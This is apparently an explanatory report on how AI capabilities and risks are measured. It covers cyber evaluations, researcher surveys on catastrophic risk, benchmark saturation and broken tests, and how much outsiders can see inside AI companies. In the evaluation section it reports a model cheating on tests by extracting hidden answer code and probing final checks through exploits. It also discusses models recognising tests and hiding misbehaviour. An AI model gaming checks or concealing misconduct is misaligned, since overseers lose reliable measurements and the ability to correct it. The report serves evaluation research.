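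Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) says it is unclear whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The size of the jump is also uncertain, because AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Generous testing does not explain the jump. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, and without the limit the models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon.

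AISI was describing past results and warned against treating its trends as forecasts, so it didn't make a failed prediction the way the virology experts did. But Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that cyber capabilities were advancing "much faster than we expected". Forecasters in AI Digest's survey also underestimated scores on Cybench, the benchmark based on hacking competitions.

Cyber tests are probably a better guide to practical harm than the VCT, because the AI does the work itself rather than relying on a beginner to follow its advice. AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model must complete a long attack. In December 2025 it wrote that models still struggled with realistic exercises like these. By May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's current ranges, one in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten.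 However, these networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them. AISI is now building ranges with active defences, which should give a better idea of how well such attacks would work against a well-protected organisation.

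## How well do AI researchers know the case for and against catastrophic risk?

Most AI researchers know at least a little about the alignment problem, but in the only survey to cover the question, far fewer were familiar with the specific arguments for why misaligned AI could be catastrophic. Larger surveys cover what researchers worry about or how likely they think a catastrophe is, and the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. These surveys provide a lot of information about researchers' opinions but little evidence of whether they have understood the arguments.

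### Field's survey of 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts on how well they knew some ideas from AI safety and what they thought about the risks. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme that Field also took part in.

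Participants rated how familiar they were with eight ideas and then how much they agreed with nine statements, which Field based on interviews with AI researchers. Some statements were common objections to the case for catastrophic risk, such as that AGI is too far away to worry about, that future AI will be a tool without goals of its own, or that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves.

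About 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the results table). But 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a risk can deserve attention and still be exaggerated.

| Idea | Never heard of it or only heard of it |
|---|---|
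| Alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser) | 77% |
| Machine-learning algorithms | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |

Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. For example, an AI whose only goal is to prove theorems has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't prove theorems once it is off.

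Of the experts Field surveyed, 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name. Field's abstract is therefore wrong to say that only 21% had heard of it.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. For example, 43% of the experts didn't know the term "empirical risk minimisation", which means choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data. Many machine-learning researchers do this every day. Similarly, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence.

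### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. In his data, the better people knew instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. He calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but this correlation is only −0.23. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in opinion that familiarity accounts for:

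(−0.23)² ≈ 0.05

Familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation. If all 111 people answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.40 to −0.05, so the true correlation could be anywhere from moderate to close to zero.

Some of Field's more impressive-looking comparisons are based on small groups. Of the roughly 26 people familiar with scalable oversight, only about four (15%) agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Of those who knew instrumental convergence, about seven (29%) thought that future AI would be a tool without its own goals, again compared with 41% of the others. If nine or ten had thought so, the two groups would have been equal.

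A handful of safety researchers may also explain much of the correlation. The averages that Field reports for them are all consistent with a group of seven people. They know the terms because of their jobs, and they strongly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the 0-to-4 familiarity scale, a rough calculation suggests that this difference alone would produce a correlation of about −0.17. Recalculating the correlation without them would show whether the other researchers follow the same pattern.

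Even a strong correlation would not show that ignorance causes low concern. People who worry about AI probably read more about it, and people who found the arguments unconvincing at first have little reason to learn the terminology.

Field also ran a small experiment that tests more directly why people are unconcerned. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. If people were unconcerned mainly because they hadn't come across the arguments, the warnings should have changed some minds. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change could have been due to chance. The experiment is only weak evidence against Field's explanation, because only 87 people got past this stage,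 or about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

Many participants also had a reason to be unconcerned that had little to do with terminology. Only 27% thought existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, and 42% thought AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Someone with these views could know every argument about advanced AI and still prefer to work on something else.

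### Do people who know the arguments agree?

Field asked about terms used by people who worry about catastrophic risk, but not whether those people know the best objections. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning concepts. If sceptics should learn what instrumental convergence is, people who worry should also learn why many engineers doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI.

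Knowing the arguments doesn't make people agree, either. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts, who certainly know the arguments. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Seven accepted some version of the standard story, in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Asked whether the first human-level AI would be much like today's language models, seven said roughly yes and four roughly no. McLean found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected, though his sample was small and not representative.

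### What do researchers worry about most?

A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries and asked them, "What worries you most about AI?" The researchers answered in their own words, and the team read and sorted 3,718 answers by topic. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

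Only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk, but researchers who left it out may still be concerned about it. No topic came up in more than about a tenth of the answers, and only 4.5% mentioned bias, though far more AI researchers than that presumably think biased algorithms can do harm. Existential risk ranked 16th out of 50 categories, and several others were closely related to it, including alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%, but the share of answers that mentioned at least one of them is probably somewhat lower because one answer could count towards several topics.

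Karanam is right that extinction isn't the main worry of most AI researchers. But the survey can't show how many consider it a serious possibility, because a researcher who puts the risk at 10% may still worry more about fake news, which is already happening.

### What happens when researchers have to give a probability?

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest survey, in December 2024, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after those invited by mistake were excluded, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

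AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Concern may have risen less than the median suggests, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small change in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

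The median also hides how much researchers disagree. A quarter of them gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, according to figures in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

Different respondents got different versions of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives two narrower versions from the 2023 round, one about humans failing to control advanced AI and one about the next 100 years. The narrower events can't be more likely than the general one, but in the 2024 round the mean for all three versions combined was 18.2%, almost the same as for the general version alone. Respondents may expect nearly all the danger to come from loss of control and within a century, but it seems at least as likely that many were expressing a general level of worry rather than estimating the probability of a specific event.

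### How out of date are the answers?

AI Impacts also asks researchers when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, around 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. When researchers in the latest round were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, the date was 2098. Yudkowsky noticed this gap in the 2016 survey, when it was 77 years, and it has since shrunk only to 56 years.

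AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 survey 21 months later, in September 2026. At 14 points a year, the frontier would have risen by about 25 ECI points in that time, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The median date had moved five years closer in the 14 months before the survey, so the same researchers would probably not say 2042 today. The survey also reaches relatively few people at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to invite.

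### The dispute over framing and funding

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers objected to the survey's 2023 round. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions took the perspective of people who expect doom. For example, some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

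Dietterich's example doesn't apply to the best-known result, since the extinction question refers only to "future AI advances". But both researchers are right that respondents didn't have to explain their numbers, and Dietterich doubts that most of them analyzed the risk carefully. If he is right, the median of 10% reflects their feelings about the risk rather than their knowledge of it.

Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on existential risk from AI. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. The funding is a good reason to check the wording of the survey questions, and readers can do so because the questions are public.

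The low response rate is a more serious problem. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI would be less likely to open the survey. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about differences between the groups they could compare, but worried researchers within each group may still have been more likely to respond.

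A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. Suppose only 25% of the people who didn't respond would have said the same. Then the share among everyone invited would be

0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 25% ≈ 28%

This would still be a large minority of the field, but not half of it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides an extreme example of self-selection. Before a public event at Harvard, attendees answered almost the same extinction question as AI Impacts' respondents in 2023. Their median was around 50%, ten times the median of AI Impacts' respondents. The event was more than two years later and the wording differed slightly, but most of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

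### Five questions, five impressions

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll in which the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it is that an AI capable of improving itself will pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The table compares this poll with the others, which asked different kinds of questions.

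| Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What worries you most about AI? | 3.4% mentioned existential risk | Karanam |
| How likely is extinction or a similar loss of human power? | Median of 10% | Portfolio |
| How concerning is a powerful AI with badly set goals? | 46% said substantially or extremely | Portfolio |
| Is a major risk from self-improving AI plausible within five years? | 30.4% said very and 33.3% somewhat | Playtech |
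| Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed | Field |

A journalist could accurately report from the first row that AI researchers don't fear extinction, and from the last that most of them take catastrophe seriously. The results differ because people name extinction unprompted only if it matters more to them than everything else about AI, while very little worry is enough for them to agree that researchers should be concerned.

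The UCL and AI Impacts surveys conflict much less on similar questions. AI Impacts also asked respondents to rate their concern about a list of scenarios for the next thirty years, and 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making it easier to spread false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Researchers in the UCL survey also mentioned misinformation more often than existential risk. The AI Impacts percentages are about ten times as high because respondents could express concern about every item on the list.

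### The Delphi study of 272 specialists

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and then have time to reconsider and change their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025 with 272 specialists in AI risk, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks, those who considered themselves experts on it divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

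They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
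| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The severity scores are so close together that their order means little. The probabilities are not comparable with AI Impacts' 10%, because "catastrophic" includes much smaller disasters than extinction. It covers any disaster that causes a financial loss of more than $100 billion or more than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after testers pointed out that some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

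The experts agreed much more about who is exposed than about how severe the harm could be. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if more than 60% of the experts chose the median and at least 90% were within one point of it. By this standard, the experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings for groups judged extremely vulnerable to a risk, and on 14% for groups judged moderately vulnerable. Most of the experts also gave the main responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. But they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI.

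They didn't agree on priorities either. When all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Picking at random would have given each risk 12.5%. They specialise in AI risk and had three rounds to read each other's arguments, so unfamiliarity with the case probably doesn't explain their disagreement. They may be more worried than other experts, though, because many volunteered and they rated only risks in their own fields.

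### Can a survey measure knowledge?

A survey can measure knowledge if it asks questions that people can get wrong. The Virology Capabilities Test does this for virologists, but none of these surveys does it for the arguments about AI risk. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% or at 50% may have studied the arguments for years or never thought about them.

Field came closest to measuring how well researchers know the arguments, but his participants rated their own familiarity. A third said they knew almost nothing about the alignment problem, and most said they knew little about the more specific ideas. These results support a limited version of the claim that researchers haven't studied the arguments. Familiarity has probably grown since then, because AI risk has been in the news so much in 2026.

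The optional written answers in Field's survey show more about what participants understand than the ratings do. One participant objected that language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". This is a reason to worry less about today's models, but it doesn't address the instrumental convergence argument, which is about systems that have been given a goal. Another participant, criticising one of the texts, compared its extrapolations to Ray Kurzweil's argument that computers will match human intelligence once a chip has as many transistors as the brain has neurons. That participant clearly knew a version of the argument and had a reason for rejecting it.

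A better survey would ask researchers to write the strongest argument for catastrophic risk and the strongest against it. People who hold each view could then judge the answers without knowing who wrote them. This would take much more work than asking for a percentage, but it would identify both sceptics who have never understood the case for concern and worried researchers who can't explain why anyone disagrees.

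## Can today's tests still measure the strongest models?

Tests can still show that a strong model can do something, but they have become poor at showing what it can't do. The best models solve nearly everything on some benchmarks, other benchmarks contain many faulty tasks, and a different set-up can raise the same model's score from 63% to almost 100%. Testers keep building harder tests, but several prominent ones stayed useful for less than 18 months.

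### What a score of 97.6% hides

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of a few dozen extremely hard math problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%, though Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a launch-day figure of 6.25%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

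The last score isn't strictly comparable with the others, because Epoch had corrected the problems in June 2026 and kept 43 of them. It addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including the easier tiers. But the corrections can explain only a little of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% would have solved about 9% of the valid ones, still far below 97.6%.

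Near the top of a benchmark, each problem has to carry far too much weight. Rearranging the ECI formula gives a model's capability C from its score s and the benchmark's difficulty D and slope α:

C = D + (1/α) × ln(s / (1 − s))

If we use the slope of 0.21 that Epoch estimated for ARC-AGI as an illustration, going from 21 to 22 correct answers out of 43 raises the estimate by 0.4 ECI points, or less than two weeks of progress at the recent pace. Going from 41 to 42 raises it by 3.4 points, or about three months, so a single lucky answer or grading error near the top of the scale changes the estimate nearly eight times as much as one near the middle. If a model answers all 43 correctly, the formula puts no upper limit on the estimate.

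OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the time Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* came out. The new model could beat its predecessor on Tier 4 by at most 2.4 percentage points, however much better at mathematics it was.

Saturation matters less when a test serves only as a warning. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. That score is enough to justify precautions. But if the next model also scores 100%, the benchmark can't show whether the precautions that were adequate for Astra are still adequate.

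### When the answer key is wrong

In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix software, and used it to track progress under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI dropped the benchmark in February 2026, explaining in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that contamination was increasing, meaning that models had seen the problems in training.

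OpenAI had also audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. The tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score at most about 84%.

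AI Digest's respondents, whose forecasts for this benchmark were too high, may therefore have expected too much of the benchmark rather than of AI.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. The next day, a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared on the forum LessWrong. One contributor to the discussion audited all the tasks and found 15–24% of them unsolvable, in some cases because the tests required the exact class names that the original programmers had chosen. They reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

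OpenAI eventually reached a similar conclusion. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken, and the company stopped recommending the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that some tasks are too strict, too vague or misleading because they come from real software projects. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

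If the broken 30% of tasks were impossible, a model that solved 60% of all the tasks would have solved 86% of the valid ones. Copied solutions make a model look more capable than it is. These two errors don't reliably cancel out, and OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments companies make that a model is safe enough to release.

Errors in very hard tests can stay hidden for a long time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One was in the grading software, so Epoch could rescore old answers and credit models that had been right. A much larger correction came in June, 11 months after Tier 4 launched. While every model fails a problem, a wrong answer key looks the same as a hard question. The mistake probably becomes noticeable only once good models keep giving the same "wrong"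 answer.

### How long is GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon?

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, has a different weakness because METR has too few long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, out of 228, but only five take 16 hours or longer. With six attempts at each, a model's result at that length depends on about 30 runs. Within weeks, METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* that even the expanded set was "now nearly saturated".

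When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

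| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the first figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The last figure would mean it could do almost seven weeks of full-time work. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five working years.

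METR rejected all three numbers, which came from different ways of scoring attempts in which the model cheated. Counting these attempts as failures can make the model look too weak, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which were the ones METR most needed. METR also thinks that how often a model cheats depends partly on the wording of prompts and task instructions.

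The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The usual assumption holds fairly well outside that range, but above 16 hours there is almost nothing to check it against.

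### One model, 17.5% or 98%

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results in two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions.

In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The difference depends heavily on the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

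| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low effort, the choice of harness changes the score by about 80 percentage points. More reasoning doesn't reliably raise the score in the Standard harness, where the model did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little.

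A tester can't avoid the problem just by spending more. The 99.9% result cost less than the 62.7% result, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000, because the model wasted less effort when it could reuse its earlier reasoning.

ARC Prize sensibly treats the two harnesses as measuring different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, which makes comparisons fair. The Provider Adapter harness is closer to how a customer would use the model. The higher score is the relevant one for judging danger, since someone who wants to misuse a model will choose the set-up that works best.

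Other disagreements between testers have similar causes. Epoch's FrontierMath scores for OpenAI's o3 differed from OpenAI's own. Epoch says OpenAI may have used better supporting software, allowed more computing, or tested a different subset of the problems. Missing settings are a nuisance in academic papers, but here even two well-resourced organisations couldn't fully explain why their results differed.

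### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. This can make tests a less reliable guide to ordinary use, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or show less ability than it has.

The effect is more serious for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found this somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed the misbehaviour and told METR about it, so OpenAI would probably also have noticed something worse. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

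METR's reasoning is sound, but it makes a clean result hard to interpret. The developer may have fixed the problem, or the model may have become better at hiding it. METR says that ordinary pre-release testing can't distinguish between the two, and that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Presence and absence

If a model solves a new problem without cheating, it has the ability to solve it. If it fails, the tester knows only that it failed with those tools and settings, on those attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a task each time it tries. The probability that it fails n attempts in a row is

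(1 − 0.1)^n

If a model can do a task 10% of the time, METR's usual six runs have about a 53% chance of missing that ability, because all six would fail. Even after six failures, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 39%. A 10% success rate would frustrate an ordinary customer but may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

Real results also vary between runs. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but not the same six, so it solved eight in total. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports the results of running GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times. Each extra run added fewer new problems, and the share solved at least once seemed to level off below 50%. Pooling every run of every model raised that share to 57%, and Epoch guessed that more runs would not bring it to 70%.

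Repeated runs like these are much better evidence of a limit than a single score, but this limit applied only to the models of the time in Epoch's set-ups.

Evidence that an ability is present can mislead too, but testers have better ways to check it. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the earlier version of Tier 4. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch withheld. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a model that had memorised the answers would be expected to do better on the problems OpenAI could see. Testers can also read a successful attempt to see whether the model cheated. They have no equivalent way to find out what a model that failed could have done in a better set-up.

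Safety decisions often depend on judging that a model lacks a dangerous capability. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. METR's own measurement had failed, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion was probably right, because a jump from existing models to full automation would have been enormous and should have shown up elsewhere. But the trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, because extrapolating from it assumes that no jump occurred.

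### Do replacements arrive fast enough?

Four of the best-known tests didn't last long, although test developers are trying to keep up. Epoch corrected FrontierMath, METR has made longer tasks, and ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmark could test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

| Test | Published | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI dropped it in February 2026 | 18 months |
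| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Epoch declared it saturated in September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Astra reached 99.9% in September 2026 | 6 months |
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | January 2026 | METR warned about values above 16 hours in May 2026 | 3 months |

These are prominent tests that had problems, so they may not be typical. And ARC-AGI-3 still separates models in its Standard harness. But we can't expect a new benchmark to last for years.

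METR published its replacement on 20 November 2026, a little over six months after the warning. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months, it tripled in that time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) bases the update on public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The times are estimates. To time a professional on a 100-hour task, METR would have to pay for two and a half weeks of work per attempt. Estimates make longer tests affordable, but any error in them also affects the time horizon.

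METR also added more open-ended tasks. In one, models scored philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people. In another, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers judged. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Either way, the models were much weaker at designing evaluations than at coding.

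These tasks are less tidy than the older ones, whose tidiness Naam attributes to testers' reliance on tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change but said much more work was needed. Judging open-ended work is slow, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Combined indices help with saturation because they can drop old benchmarks and add new ones without starting a new scale. But they can't measure anything the underlying benchmarks leave out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that when METR used Anthropic's index to estimate the company's acceleration, it warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. METR therefore also interviewed staff and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October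 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, which it has not yet trained to be useful assistants. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Tracking perplexity avoids faulty tasks and most problems with harnesses, and it gives the model no task to cheat on. But outsiders can't calculate perplexity for a model they can't access, and it doesn't show whether a model could help make a weapon.

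Trials with people, such as Active Site's, come closest to showing what a beginner can do with a new model, but they are the slowest replacement for an outdated test. Testers can replace a mathematics benchmark within months, but they have no comparably quick alternative to these trials.

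## How much of what the laboratories know can outsiders see?

Outsiders can find out a fair amount about the models they can use, but very little about models that exist only inside a company. They usually learn about a new model months after its developer does, and much of what they learn comes from the developer's own measurements. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have been bringing outside evaluators into their companies, but on very different terms.

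### From training to outside study

Knowledge of a new model spreads in roughly six stages. The people who train it learn first, by testing checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. Other staff then use the model for their own work. Next, the company may give access to selected testers, such as METR or a government institute, and then to a limited group of customers, such as the vetted organisations that can use Claude Mythos 5.2. The public gets access after that, and independent researchers publish their studies last.

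A company may also train a model and never release it. During its investigation of Anthropic, METR identified a model from 2022 that the company had never released, according to The Indian Express. The three newest models were also unreleased when METR reported. Anthropic finished training the oldest of them, Model 2, in July 2026. The table counts the days between the end of that training and METR's work, using the dates Infobae gives for the work and assuming that training ended on July 31.

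| Event | Date | Days after training ended |
|---|---|---|
| METR begins its investigation | 12 August | 12 |
| METR finishes | 29 October | 90 |
| METR publishes its report | 5 November | 97 |

If training ended on 1 July, each count is 30 days longer, so the public learned about Model 2 between 97 and 127 days after Anthropic finished it. At 14 ECI points a year, the public frontier rises by 3.7 to 4.9 points in that time. That is less than half the median gap in *Frontier Lag*, so slow research may put a typical academic paper further behind than company secrecy does. But the two delays add up, because *Frontier Lag* compares papers only with the best public model.

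The public also learned about Model 2 without being able to test it. Even METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration used benchmark scores that Anthropic provided. Because METR used codenames, its report does not show whether Claude Fable 5.2, released four days later, is one of the three models.

Data from unreleased models changed the estimated acceleration only modestly. With each major release, Anthropic publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7, and METR got 1.9 after including the newer models. All three figures lie within METR's 95% confidence interval, so a careful reader of the system cards would have come close to METR's estimate.

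METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### What do companies publish?

Companies publish a lot about how their models score on tests and much less about how they made those models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training as examples of information that can be too commercially sensitive to share. METR saw Anthropic's data on computing power and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but readers have to take METR's word for this. They also have to rely on estimates to tell whether a closed model exceeds a legal threshold for training compute.

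According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), companies' use of system cards and similar risk documentation is also uneven, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

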